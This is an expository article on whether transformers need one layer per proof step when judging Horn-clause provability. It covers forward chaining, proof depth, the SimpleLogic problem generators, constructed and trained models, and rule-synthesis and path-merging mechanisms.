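# Reading provability from the layers of a transformer, and whether layer depth matches proof depth

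## Provability, proof depth and transformer layers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. If someone gives it a few facts, some if-then rules and a statement, and asks it to say immediately whether the statement follows, all of the reasoning has to happen inside that stack. This raises the questions of whether the model needs one layer for each step of the proof and, if so, whether a researcher can see those steps in the layers. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) states without qualification that a chain of k inference hops takes k layers. However, its argument treats each layer as one level of a graph of AND and OR operations, and researchers would have to measure whether a trained model uses its layers that way. They would first need to define a "step", because the same proof can have two, three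 or six steps depending on how one counts.

### Horn clauses and forward chaining

The problems come from a small fragment of propositional logic. Its basic statements are predicates, which at this level are just names for something that may hold or not, such as "Alice is lonely". Its rules are Horn clauses, which have the form

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B

or in words, "if A₁ and … and Aₙ, then B". The As are the premises and B is the conclusion. A fact is a rule with no premises, so its conclusion holds unconditionally. The name honours the logician Alfred Horn, who pointed out the significance of such clauses in 1951. (Strictly, rules of exactly this shape are "definite clauses", and the Horn class is slightly wider. The difference doesn't matter for these problems.)

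The fragment is easy to reason in because its rules cannot conclude "B or C", which would require splitting a proof into cases, or "not B", which could overturn an earlier conclusion. Since no conclusion is ever overturned, the set of known predicates only grows.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a predicate as provable if it is a given fact, or if a given rule concludes it and all of that rule's premises are provable. All other predicates are unprovable, which is weaker than being false. According to the textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a "no" from such a system means only that the given knowledge doesn't determine whether the predicate is true.

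Forward chaining is the standard way to find out what is provable. It starts from the facts. In each round it checks every rule against the predicates known so far, and wherever all the premises of a rule are among them, the rule "fires" and its conclusion joins the known set. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing. If F₀ is the set of facts, then

Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ ∪ { B : some rule A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B has all its premises in Fₖ }

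Take a chain with one fact, A, and four rules: A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E. The query is E, the predicate whose provability is in question.

| Round | Rule that fires for the first time | Known afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (facts only) | A |
| 1 | A → B | A, B |
| 2 | B → C | A, B, C |
| 3 | C → D | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | D → E | A, B, C, D, E |

A fifth round would add nothing, so the set has reached its fixed point, and E is provable. Each round applies the rules only to the set left by the previous round. If the algorithm used each new conclusion immediately, a single pass down the list of rules would reach E, and the number of rounds would depend on the order of the rules.

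Every round before the fixed point adds at least one predicate, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of predicates. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) gives this limit as the classical bound. It also constructs a numerical update on a vector of scores and proves by induction that, after d applications, the predicates scoring above one half are exactly those that d rounds of forward chaining derive. The round is therefore a natural unit for anything that computes by repeatedly applying one operation. This does not establish whether it is also the natural unit for a trained transformer.

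### Proof depth

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) defines the proof depth δ of a provable query as the number of the round in which forward chaining first derives it. A fact has depth 0. In the chain, B has depth 1 and E has depth 4.

The same number falls out of the shape of the proof, without any mention of an algorithm. Draw the proof as a tree with the query at the root, the premises that yield it one level down, and facts at the leaves. Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2019), in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog*, do this for Datalog, a database language whose rules are Horn clauses with variables. The height of a proof tree is one more than the height of its tallest subproof. For a query Q that is not a fact, this gives

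δ(Q) = 1 + min over rules concluding Q of max( δ(A₁), …, δ(Aₙ) )

The definition takes the maximum over a rule's premises because the rule can't apply until all of them are proved. It takes the minimum over rules because any one rule is enough to prove Q, so the shallowest proof sets Q's depth.

Without the minimum, depth would have no definite value. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a computer program that contains both "b = a" and "a = b". A proof about what b refers to can go round that loop any number of times, so the same conclusion has infinitely many valid proofs, each deeper than the last. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) therefore singles out the minimal-depth proof trees, where depth is the longest path from root to leaf. According to *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022), after i rounds, a suitably optimised round-by-round evaluation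 has accounted for the minimal-depth trees of depth at most i.

Zhao and colleagues report that minimal proof trees in real analyses of Java programs can exceed a height of 200. By comparison, Vompa and Tammet train their models on problems up to depth 6 and test them on problems up to depth 12.

**Size.** The size of a proof is the number of rule applications in it. For the chain, size and depth are both 4, which makes it easy to forget that they differ. They come apart as soon as a rule needs two premises that each take some work. *Propositional Definite Clauses* has a handy case, with facts d and e and these rules:

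- e → c
- d ∧ e → b
- g ∧ e → b
- b ∧ c → a
- a ∧ g → f

The query is a. In round 1, two rules fire in parallel and make b and c known. In round 2, b ∧ c → a fires, which proves a. The proof has size 3 and depth 2.

The gap between proof depth and proof size can get much wider. If every rule has three premises and each premise needs its own subproof, a tree of depth 3 contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 rule applications. No fixed formula converts one measure into the other, and the shallowest proof may not be the smallest. Suppose a fact F gives X, Y and Z by one rule each, and X ∧ Y ∧ Z → Q. This proof of Q has depth 2 and size 4. Adding the rules F → U, U → V and V → Q gives a second proof with depth 3 and size 3. The proof depth of Q is still 2 because it is the depth of the shallowest proof, even though the second proof is smaller.

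**Backward search.** Backward chaining starts from the query, picks a rule that concludes it, and treats that rule's premises as new goals. For the query a above, the textbook's derivation replaces a with b and c, then b with d and e, and continues until no goals remain. This takes six replacements, including the steps that check off facts (the derivation checks e twice). A search that tries g ∧ e → b first reaches a dead end because nothing concludes g. The amount of work therefore depends on which rules the search picks, but the depth of the shallowest proof doesn't. Vompa and Tammet note that for provable queries the shortest derivation has the same length whether it starts from the facts or from the query.

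**The written proof.** The length of a model's written reasoning is another separate quantity. Vompa and Tammet generate training examples of written reasoning with a solver that scans the rules from left to right, applies the first one that yields something new, and stops once it has derived the query. The solver writes conclusions one at a time, so b and c above would take two steps even though they belong to one round. It can also write conclusions that the proof never uses.

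One of Zhang and colleagues' sample problems shows how many derivations can fall outside the proof. It has 66 rules and three facts (Alice is shiny, tender and lonely), and the query is whether Alice is dull. The proof has depth 3 and size 3: lonely gives tame, tame gives friendly, and friendly gives dull. Forward chaining derives three new adjectives in round 1, four in round 2 and five in round 3, but only three of those twelve belong to the proof. A solver that works down the list of rules could record many of the other nine before it reaches dull.

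### Queries that have no proof

An unprovable query has no proof tree and therefore no proof depth. One can still consider the effort needed to establish that no proof exists, but this depends on the search procedure and on whether it starts from the facts or from the query.

Zhang and colleagues measure depth backwards. For a query labelled "false", they find the shallowest failing branch in each possible proof tree and take the greatest of those depths. Vompa and Tammet use forward chaining instead, and define δ as the last round that adds a new predicate. In another of the printed sample problems, the only fact is that Alice is frail, and the query is whether she is disgusted. Round 1 adds helpless and broad-minded, round 2 adds impatient, and round 3 adds long. No rule can add anything after that, so δ is 3.

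Zhang and colleagues list this problem at depth 3 as well, but the two measures can differ widely. If the chain from A to E keeps the fact A and the query is G, a predicate that no rule concludes, backward search fails immediately, while forward chaining runs for four rounds before it has nothing left to derive. If an unrelated fact F replaces A and the query is E, backward search goes through four rules before it finds that A is missing, while forward chaining stops at round 0. Backward search also needs protection against loops. Given a → b and b → a, an unprotected depth-first search for a never ends, while forward chaining stops.

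Vompa and Tammet chose the forward measure so that a single number, the rounds of forward chaining needed before the answer is certain, would describe both provable and unprovable queries. They also chose it because balancing the unprovable problems by backward depth had left most of them with shallow forward depth, which gave models a clue to the label.

Using δ for unprovable queries assumes that the model reasons by forward chaining. Adding a long chain of rules unconnected to an unprovable query raises δ, even though a reasoner working backwards from the query would never use those rules. A model that reaches "unprovable" in fewer layers than δ may therefore have a fast way of chaining forwards, or it may be doing something like a backward search. The proof depth of a provable query doesn't have this ambiguity, so provable queries make a cleaner test. There is also an off-by-one problem,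 because forward chaining has to run one more round after the last productive one to confirm that nothing new can be derived.

### What a transformer does with such a problem

A transformer processes its input as tokens, which for ordinary text are words or pieces of words. Vompa and Tammet use one token per predicate. A problem with the facts 0 and 1, the rule 1 → 2 and the query 3 becomes six tokens: the two facts, the rule's premise, its conclusion, a separator and the query. Each token starts as a vector, which is a list of 256 numbers in their standard model. They add further vectors that mark a token's role as fact, premise, conclusion or query, so that the model doesn't have to parse the input.

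Each layer in turn rewrites these vectors. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The standard model has 8 layers, and the other trained models have from 2 to 128.

A typical layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the other tokens, forms a weighted average of what they hold, and adds the result to the token's own hidden state. This can let the token for a rule's conclusion pick up, from elsewhere in the input, whether the premises are known. Each layer does this once, for all tokens at the same time. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each hidden state separately. Vompa and Tammet suggest, but have not shown, that attention could find out whether the premises hold and the feed-forward network could then record that the conclusion is proved. In their experiments,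 8-layer models with a feed-forward part did no better overall than models without one.

Layers run in a fixed order, each working on the output of the one before, and nothing flows back. Within a layer everything is parallel, so Vompa and Tammet count time in layers. Adding rules to a problem makes the computation wider but doesn't give the model more layers, so the number of layers should be compared with proof depth rather than problem size. In principle, the model could apply all the rules that fire in the same round in a single layer, however many there are. A rule that depends on another rule's conclusion seems to need a later layer, unless the model can first combine the two rules into one, which is known as rule synthesis. For example, it would combine A → B and B → C into A → C before applying any fact.

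It also matters which tokens each token can attend to. Most models that generate text use a causal mask, which limits attention to earlier tokens. If a logic problem's rules are shuffled so that B → C comes before A → B, the tokens of B → C cannot receive the information that B is provable, however many layers the model has. Only later tokens can combine the two rules. A bidirectional mask lets every token attend to every other. BERT, the older model that Zhang and colleagues trained, uses one throughout. Vompa and Tammet use a mixed mask, bidirectional over the problem statement and causal over the answer. On LP problems (one of the generated kinds described below) with at most 30 predicates and depth up to 6, bidirectional visibility raised the accuracy of immediate answers by 8.4 percentage points on average, although the gain varied a lot between configurations (a standard deviation of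 7.1).

A model can produce an answer in two ways. In direct prediction, it gives its verdict immediately after the query, so its sequential computation is limited to one pass through the layers. With chain of thought, it writes intermediate conclusions first. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, which takes another pass through all the layers, so a proof of depth 12 can be spread over a dozen or more passes. The question of whether each proof step takes one layer concerns direct prediction. To answer it, researchers use a probe, a simple function that reads a property such as provability from a hidden state.

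### How the test problems are made

Comparing layers with proof depth requires thousands of problems whose proof depth is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues defined a space of such problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem has 5 to 30 predicates, drawn from 150 adjectives that carry no meaning for the task, and at most four times as many rules as predicates. Every rule has one to three premises, and depths run from 0 to 6. Sampling uniformly from this space is impractical because large problems so outnumber small ones that over 99.99% of the samples would have 30 predicates and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other generators, plus a variant of the second. Vompa and Tammet reuse all three and describe them in detail.

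**Rule-Priority (RP)** draws the rules first and then computes the label by forward chaining. The generator picks the number of predicates, then the number of rules (from zero to four times the number of predicates) and the number of facts (up to the number of predicates). For each rule it draws two to four different predicates at random and makes the last one the conclusion, so the rules have no overall direction. It also picks the facts and the query at random.

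**Label-Priority (LP)** assigns truth values before it generates rules. The generator arranges the predicates in ordered levels and randomly labels each one true or false, with at least one of each per level. It then gives every predicate above the first level a rule whose premises come from the level just below and share its truth value. The true predicates of the first level become the facts. To hide this structure, the generator adds at most three random distractor rules per predicate, discarding any that would lead from entirely true premises to a false conclusion.

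The labels that the generator assigned in advance are correct because every true predicate can be derived from the facts through the backbone, level by level, and no rule has only true premises and a false conclusion. Forward chaining can therefore never derive a false predicate. The level of a true predicate is only an upper limit on its depth, because a distractor rule may allow a shorter proof. Finding the depth still requires running the algorithm.

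**LP\*** changes the distractor rules. Each one now concludes a true predicate on an intermediate level from premises on that level or later ones, so these rules tend to run against the direction of the backbone. Zhang and colleagues describe the purpose as creating more alternative proof trees, while Vompa and Tammet describe it as creating more cyclic dependencies. Both descriptions fit, since a rule that runs from a later level back to an earlier one can create a cycle and also gives its conclusion another possible derivation. LP\* also lets a false predicate depend on both true and false premises, where the LP backbone would use only false ones.

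Before any balancing, RP and LP problems with at most 30 predicates are about the same size, averaging roughly 35 and 38 rules. LP rules are simpler, averaging 1.68 premises against 2.00 for RP in the problems that Vompa and Tammet tested. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of queries in random problems falls off exponentially with proof depth, even when every problem had 30 predicates, 30 rules and 3 facts. To get enough deep problems, they kept generating and discarding problems until they had 50,000 training problems for each combination of depth and label. Zhang and colleagues had likewise collected 80,000 per depth.

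Whether a query is provable does not depend on which generator produced the problem, so a model that derives its answers should be about as accurate on LP as on RP at the same depth. If the model instead relies on a statistical regularity of one generator, it should do worse on the other. Vompa and Tammet therefore train on RP problems and treat accuracy on LP as the harder test.

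## Forward chaining at one step per layer

A transformer can run forward chaining most directly by doing one round in each layer. Suppose the hidden states mark each predicate as "proved" or "not proved yet". In each layer, attention checks whether each rule's premises are marked "proved" anywhere in the problem. The layer then marks the conclusion of a rule as "proved" if all its premises are, and the next layer starts from the updated marks.

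Attention has to do the lookup because, as Vompa and Tammet point out, the feed-forward network could check premises by itself only if a single hidden state described the whole problem. For a rule with one premise, attention can then simply copy the mark from the premise to the conclusion. A rule with two or three premises also needs a check that all of them hold, which suits the feed-forward network. But models without a feed-forward part did about as well, so there must be other ways to divide the work.

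### A BERT with hand-written weights

Zhang and colleagues wrote out weights that make BERT do this. According to their Theorem 1, for a BERT with n layers there exist weights that solve every SimpleLogic problem needing at most n − 2 steps of reasoning. The first layer parses the text, the last one reads out the answer, and each layer in between performs one round of forward chaining. The chain from A to E, which has depth 4, therefore needs six layers:

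| Layer | What changes | Marked true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parsing: the fact and the rules take their standard form | A |
| 2 | A → B finds a true A | A, B |
| 3 | B → C finds a true B | A, B, C |
| 4 | C → D finds a true C | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | D → E finds a true D | A, B, C, D, E |
| 6 | The answer token finds a true E | A, B, C, D, E |

Each layer checks the premises of all four rules at once. In layer 2, the premise of A → B is met, but the premise of B → C is not, because layer 2 can read only layer 1's output, in which B is not yet true.

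The weights rely on a fixed layout for the hidden state. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and the construction uses the first 256 of them as four slots of 64, three for a rule's premises and one for its conclusion. Most of a slot holds the predicate's signature, a random vector that serves as its name, and the last number holds its truth value. Rules with fewer than three premises get dummy premises that are always true. A fact P becomes the rule "True → P".

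Three attention heads, one per premise slot, then compare each premise with every conclusion in the problem. For a premise P and a conclusion R, the attention score (before the usual scaling) is

β × (signature of P · signature of R + ¼ × truth value of R)

where β is a large constant. If R is the same predicate as P and true, the score is 5β/4. If it is the same predicate but not yet proved, the score is β. A different predicate can score at most 3β/4, because the signatures are chosen so that no two of them have a product above one half. Attention turns these scores into weights that strongly favour the highest, so each head retrieves the truth value of its own premise, and prefers a true copy if there is one. With β large enough, the retrieved value is between 0.8 and 1 for a proved premise and between 0 and 0.2 for any other.

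The feed-forward network adds the three retrieved values to get a sum s, and sets the conclusion's truth value to

10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)]

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Three proved premises give at least 2.4, which produces exactly 1. If one is missing, s is at most 2.2, which produces exactly 0. This rounding matters in a deep stack, since small errors in attention would otherwise build up from layer to layer. The network also resets the premise values to zero so that the next layer can look them up again.

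The first token of the input encodes the query Q as the rule "Q → Q". This rule proves nothing new, but it makes the first token check whether Q has been proved, just as any other rule checks its premises. The answer therefore reaches the first token one layer after some rule derives Q, so the theorem has to reserve one layer at the end.

Zhang and colleagues implemented the construction in the exact architecture of BERT-base, which has 12 layers. It solved every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10, using a small proportion of the model's parameters. Eight layers would have been enough for SimpleLogic, which stops at depth 6.

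If a provable query lies deeper than the construction can reach, the query is still unmarked at the last layer, and the construction wrongly outputs "unprovable". Unprovable queries are never marked, so the construction classifies them correctly no matter how many rounds forward chaining would need to run out of new conclusions.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it gives no reason to expect training to find them. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture on sampled problems, it learned statistical shortcuts instead. The theorem also doesn't show that n − 2 steps is the maximum for n layers, since other weights might do better.

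In the construction, all the layers after the parsing layer share the same weights, so the model repeats one operation, which suggests that sharing weights could help training. Vompa and Tammet tested this with a Universal Transformer that applies a single trained layer eight times. For direct answers to LP problems with at most 30 predicates and depth up to 6, it beat the ordinary 8-layer model by 6.8 percentage points (± 3.5) when both had a feed-forward part. Without that part, the difference was 0.8 points (± 3.6), well within the uncertainty. We would expect the gain if sharing weights pushed the model towards a reusable "next round" operation, but it isn't direct evidence that the trained layer performs a round of forward chaining.

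### Trained models that take a step per layer

Training does sometimes produce a step-by-step mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), the prompt contains a tree, and the model has to predict the next step on the path to a goal node. The trained model works backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer. Its attention heads find the edge that leads into the current node and copy the parent node. With such heads in consecutive layers, a model with L layers can climb up to L − 1 levels before it outputs anything.

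The evidence for this comes from an intervention called causal scrubbing. If the account is right, the head in layer ℓ should depend only on which node lies ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. Replacing its output with the output from a different tree that shares that node should therefore leave the model's prediction unchanged. The test also showed that the heads in two layers do not fit this description across all the data, so the account is incomplete.

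Climbing a tree is much easier than backward chaining over Horn clauses. Each node has a single parent, so the model never has to choose between rules or prove several premises at once.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found a similar layer-by-layer pattern when the facts are not in the prompt. They invented people and relations between them, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on these facts together with questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" This is a 2-hop question, because the model has to find the instructor and then that person's teacher. The test questions combined facts from training in ways the model had not seen.

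To find out where each hop happens, Yao and colleagues studied a 12-layer model that had learned the 4-hop task. Probes showed that only the last token before the answer consistently held information about every person in the chain. They then replaced that token's hidden state at one layer with its hidden state from another question whose chain differed by just one person. If the probability of the correct answer fell, the model was using the information about that person at that layer.

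Changing the person at the first hop had its strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect after that. Changing the person at the second hop had its effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later hops followed in deeper layers. This pattern is better evidence that the hops happen in sequence than that each takes exactly one layer, because a hop can take up more than one layer and the model had 12 layers for only four hops.

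Yao and colleagues also trained shallower models on a smaller version of the task, with 250 people and 10 relations. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hop | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3-hop | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4-hop | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

The models needed three layers to score above 90% on two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five for four hops. Each additional hop took one more layer, but Yao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and three task lengths are too few to establish a linear law. On four-hop questions, even the 2-layer models scored above the roughly 2% expected from random guessing.

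As the number of hops increased, the amount of training data needed grew much faster than the number of layers. On the larger version, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops. For three hops, the model got 5% right with 100,000 questions and 95% with 200,000. For four hops, it got 6% with a million and 100% with two million. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential and attribute it to the number of ways to combine relations. When they kept the first two relations the same in every question, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well. Teaching the 2-hop and 3-hop tasks first cut the number of 4-hop questions needed to 100,000. A model can therefore have enough layers for a k-step computation and still fail to learn it.

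### The lower bound on layers

These experiments can't rule out a cleverer model that uses fewer layers. Yao and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound. If a transformer with a causal mask answers k-hop questions correctly, and its attention weights do not depend on the person the question is about, then for some choice of relations it must have

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits of precision, d the size of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. The number of hops may be at most two less than the number of entities.

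The proof treats the model as a conversation between Alice, who knows the relations in the question, and Bob, who knows the person. The relations come before the name in the text, so Alice can compute all of their hidden states without hearing from Bob. Bob has to compute the last four tokens, from the name onwards. Because the attention weights don't depend on the name, Alice can work out in advance what each head will add to those tokens from her part of the text, and send it to Bob. She sends one vector of pd bits per token, per head and per layer, or 4LpdH bits in total.

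These bits have to be enough to tell Bob where the whole chain of relations leads from any starting person. The more chains there are with different results, the more bits Alice must send. Yao and colleagues construct a case with just two relations. One moves every entity a step round a circle, and the other sends one particular entity off the circle to a dead end. There are at least (3/2)ᵏ chains of k such relations that never use the second one twice in a row, and each has a different overall effect. Telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be more than k/2, which gives the bound.

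For models of realistic size, the bound is very weak. The 12-layer GPT-2 in the experiments has d = 768 and H = 12. At 16 bits of precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only when a question has more than 1.2 million hops. With 500 people, the theorem covers at most 498 hops. The theorem shows that the number of layers must eventually grow in proportion to k if the model's width is fixed, but it cannot explain why the 4-hop task took five layers rather than two.

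The proof also assumes that attention doesn't depend on the person. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way that such dependence would help, but they leave open whether the proof can do without the assumption. It does seem natural for recall, where attention only has to fetch the next relation in the question and the model's weights can supply the person it leads to. In deduction over a prompt, however, attention can depend on the problem's facts and goal. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, a true copy of a predicate attracts more attention than an unproved one, so the attention weights depend on which facts the problem gives. The tree-climbing heads likewise attend to different edges for different goals. The bound therefore doesn't carry over to logic problems like those in SimpleLogic.

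### Recalling facts and applying rules

There are other reasons to be careful about using the k-hop results as evidence about deduction. A k-hop model has the same facts in its weights for every question, and to do the second hop in layer 2 or 3, it needs the relevant facts to be available in those layers, not only in layer 1. In a SimpleLogic problem, the rules are new every time and the predicates carry no meaning, so the model has no stored facts to recall. It has to learn a general procedure for matching premises with conclusions, and every layer can read the same rules from the prompt.

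The k-hop task also has no counterpart to a rule with several premises or to a query with no proof, because each relation leads from one person to exactly one other.

The difference matters most for whether a model can combine steps. Two rules in a prompt, A → B and B → C, are both present as tokens, so attention can bring them together and produce A → C. To combine the relations in "the teacher of the instructor of", a model would need the equivalent of a table showing where that pair leads from every person, and 20 relations give 400 such pairs. Since the relations come before the name, a model could in principle start combining them early. But when Yao and colleagues replaced only the feed-forward outputs at the relation words, they found effects only in the first layer, and concluded that deeper layers don't process the relations any further at those positions. Their model starts following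 the relations only at the name, one hop at a time, but this doesn't show whether a model given the rules in its prompt would do the same.

### Do k steps need k layers?

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* makes the strongest version of the one-step-per-layer claim, that k hops require k layers. The argument assumes that the problem is a graph of propositions in which each token stores the positions of its neighbours, and that attention fetches the beliefs of exactly those neighbours, where a belief is a number between 0 and 1. It also assumes that each layer performs one round of belief propagation, an algorithm in which every node updates its belief using the beliefs of its neighbours. Finally, it assumes that the graph is a tree, which guarantees that the final beliefs are exact.

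Given these premises, information about a fact can travel only one edge per layer, so it needs k layers to cross k edges. This conclusion is hard to extend to transformers in general.

The scaling theorem behind the claim shows only that d × ⌈log₂ m⌉ layers, with two attention heads each, are enough for a graph of depth d in which no factor joins more than m inputs. This can exceed one layer per hop, since rules with three premises would take two layers per level, whereas Zhang and colleagues handle them in one by using three heads. The paper's experiment with trained transformers doesn't test the claim either, because it uses a two-variable graph on which belief propagation finishes in a single round.

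The update rule also fits Horn clauses poorly. It treats two premises as independent evidence for the conclusion, and a belief of 0.5 as no evidence. If A is almost certain and nothing is known about B, the update makes C almost certain, even though the rule A ∧ B → C would not fire. Forward chaining needs a check like the one in Zhang and colleagues' feed-forward network, where a single missing premise blocks the conclusion.

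Even with the update rule repaired, two of the premises fail once a model can combine rules. Suppose the token for B → C finds A → B and copies its premise, so that it now represents A → C. The token has copied part of a rule rather than a belief, and in the next layer it will look for A instead of B, so its neighbours are no longer fixed. This adds a direct edge from A to C in the graph, which lets a fact cover two of the original steps in one layer. Restricting the problem to trees doesn't prevent this, because a simple chain is a tree, and rules are easiest to combine in a chain.

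Vompa and Tammet make a more limited claim. They hypothesize that if attention performs a single retrieval step per layer, the number of layers needed for forward chaining should grow in proportion to proof depth. They also describe rule synthesis as an alternative. In their example, each layer still scans the problem only once but retrieves rules as well as facts, so the number of layers can grow much more slowly than the proof.

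The tree-climbing model in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* suggests another way around the limit. As one token climbs from the goal, two other tokens that serve as scratch space use the same layers to climb from different nodes. If a later layer joins these partial paths, the model can cover a path with more steps than it has layers, even though no single token climbs more than one level per layer.

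## Combining rules to double the reach of each layer

Rule synthesis joins partial paths throughout a problem at once. Vompa and Tammet illustrate it on the chain from A to E. In a first pass, each rule combines with the next to give A → C, B → D and C → E. In a second pass, A → C and C → E combine into A → E. The fact A then proves E, with no need to prove B, C or D. Forward chaining would take four rounds and prove all three on the way.

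On a chain, this is the same idea as pointer doubling (or pointer jumping), a standard technique in parallel computing. Each predicate holds a pointer to the predicate it leads to. In each pass, every predicate looks up its target's pointer and adopts it as its own. If all the pointers span m steps, the new ones span 2m. They start at one step, so after p passes they span 2ᵖ steps. A chain of δ steps therefore needs the smallest p for which 2ᵖ ≥ δ, which is ⌈log₂ δ⌉, the logarithm rounded up. If each pass takes one layer and applying the fact takes another, the total is ⌈log₂ δ⌉ + 1 layers:

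| Steps in the chain | Layers for forward chaining | Layers for rule synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 64 | 64 | 7 |

These counts leave out any layers for reading the problem and producing the answer. For some lengths, a model could save one more layer by applying facts while it is still combining rules. In layer 1 it would prove B and form the two-step rules. In layer 2 it would use B → D to prove D and form the four-step rules, and in layer 3 it would apply a four-step rule to D and reach depth 7. In general, L layers would reach depth 2ᴸ − 1.

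Rule synthesis saves many layers only on long chains. At depth 6, the deepest in Vompa and Tammet's training data, forward chaining needs six layers and rule synthesis needs three or four. To distinguish the two at that depth, an experiment has to locate the computation to within a couple of layers.

### Following a single chain

Training can produce something very like pointer doubling when every item has exactly one successor. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) show this in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* with a lookup task on strings. In the string "baebcabebdea", which ends in a, the first hop finds the previous a and reads the letter after it, b. The second hop finds the b before that one and reads the letter after it, c. A k-hop question repeats the lookup k times.

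For their first result, they construct weights that let a transformer answer k-hop questions with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (here the logarithm is rounded down), one attention head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with k. By this formula, 64 hops take eight layers.

They also trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with k from 0 to 16. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8 and six-layer models up to 16. The trained models' accuracy is hard to explain if each layer follows only one hop. Their attention patterns also resembled the intermediate lookups in the construction, but this evidence comes from inspecting attention, not intervening on it.

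The third result is a lower bound that depends on a conjecture. Many computer scientists believe that parallel machines with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes each. Sanford and colleagues show that, if they are right, the number of layers needed for k hops grows at least in proportion to log k, unless the model's width or number of heads grows almost as fast as k. Doubling would then be optimal up to a constant factor.

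Yao and colleagues' models, by contrast, needed one more layer for each extra hop. The main reason is probably that the models had to retrieve the links from their weights, whereas here the prompt contains them.

The constant factor can matter in a shallow model. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies chains whose links come in any order, such as (2, 3), (1, 2), (3, 4). A starting value follows the links, and the model must output the value a fixed number of steps further along the chain. The paper replaces attention with simple rules. In the first layer, the second token of each pair picks up the first token's value. In every later layer, a token collects everything held by any earlier token that shares a value with it.

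Tian and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the longest chain L layers can follow has between 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 and (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2 steps. For three layers that means 3 or 4 steps, and for six layers between 31 and 121. The upper bound grows in powers of three because a token that holds the middle stretch of a chain can collect the stretches before and after it in the same layer. The bounds apply to the idealised rules, not to every possible transformer. Tian and colleagues also construct weights that reach the limit.

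Whether a three-layer model can manage the fourth step depends on the order of the links. Suppose the chain runs from 1 to 5. In the second layer, the token for (3, 4) can collect (2, 3) and (4, 5), while the last token collects (1, 2). In the third layer, the last token collects the stretch from 2 to 5, which completes the chain. But the causal mask lets tokens collect only from earlier ones, so this works only if the third link comes after both the second and the fourth.

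The three-layer model that Tian and colleagues trained behaved much as the rules predict:

- On three-step problems, its accuracy was perfect.
- On four-step problems, it was 46.1%: about 90% when the links came in the favourable order and about 20% otherwise.
- On five-step problems, it was 25.1%.

The split on four-step problems is the most informative of these results, because a general difficulty with longer problems wouldn't explain why accuracy depends so heavily on the position of the third link. But the experiment measures accuracy and doesn't trace the computation inside the layers.

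### Path merging in graphs that branch

A single pointer is no longer enough once A leads to both B and F. Each predicate then needs a set of everything it leads to, and doubling the reach means merging these sets.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found this in trained weights. They trained small transformers to name the next vertex on a path from a start vertex to a goal vertex in a directed graph without cycles. This is the same problem as finding a proof with one-premise rules, where the edges are the rules, the start is the fact and the goal is the query. When they replaced the edges with sentences of the form "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", training went similarly.

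The lookahead measures a problem's difficulty as roughly the number of steps a search must take before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. A six-layer model, trained on graphs of up to 41 vertices with all lookaheads equally common, became nearly perfect on lookaheads up to 20. At one step per layer, a search would cover only about 12 steps in six layers, even if it ran from the start and the goal at the same time. The model must therefore have covered more than one step in at least some layers, or used a heuristic.

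Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the transformer's computation on 2,000 test inputs. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to see what information those attention operations relied on. They found an algorithm they call path merging. Each vertex's token stores a set of vertices that the vertex can reach (or that can reach it). In each layer, the token attends to the token of a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. If vertex 1 can reach vertex 3, and 3 can reach 5, one merge records that 1 can reach 5. The sets can in theory double in size at every layer.

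Path merging explained the trained model's behavior on almost all of the test inputs, and the same analysis did not find it in an untrained model. But the trained model often failed to double its reach at each layer, because many of its merges did not use the largest sets available there. Saparov and colleagues point out that the model did not need to double its reach at every layer, since it had more layers than its graphs required. They use this to explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

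Path merging is also hard to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. At a fixed graph size of 31 vertices, larger models did not need noticeably less training.

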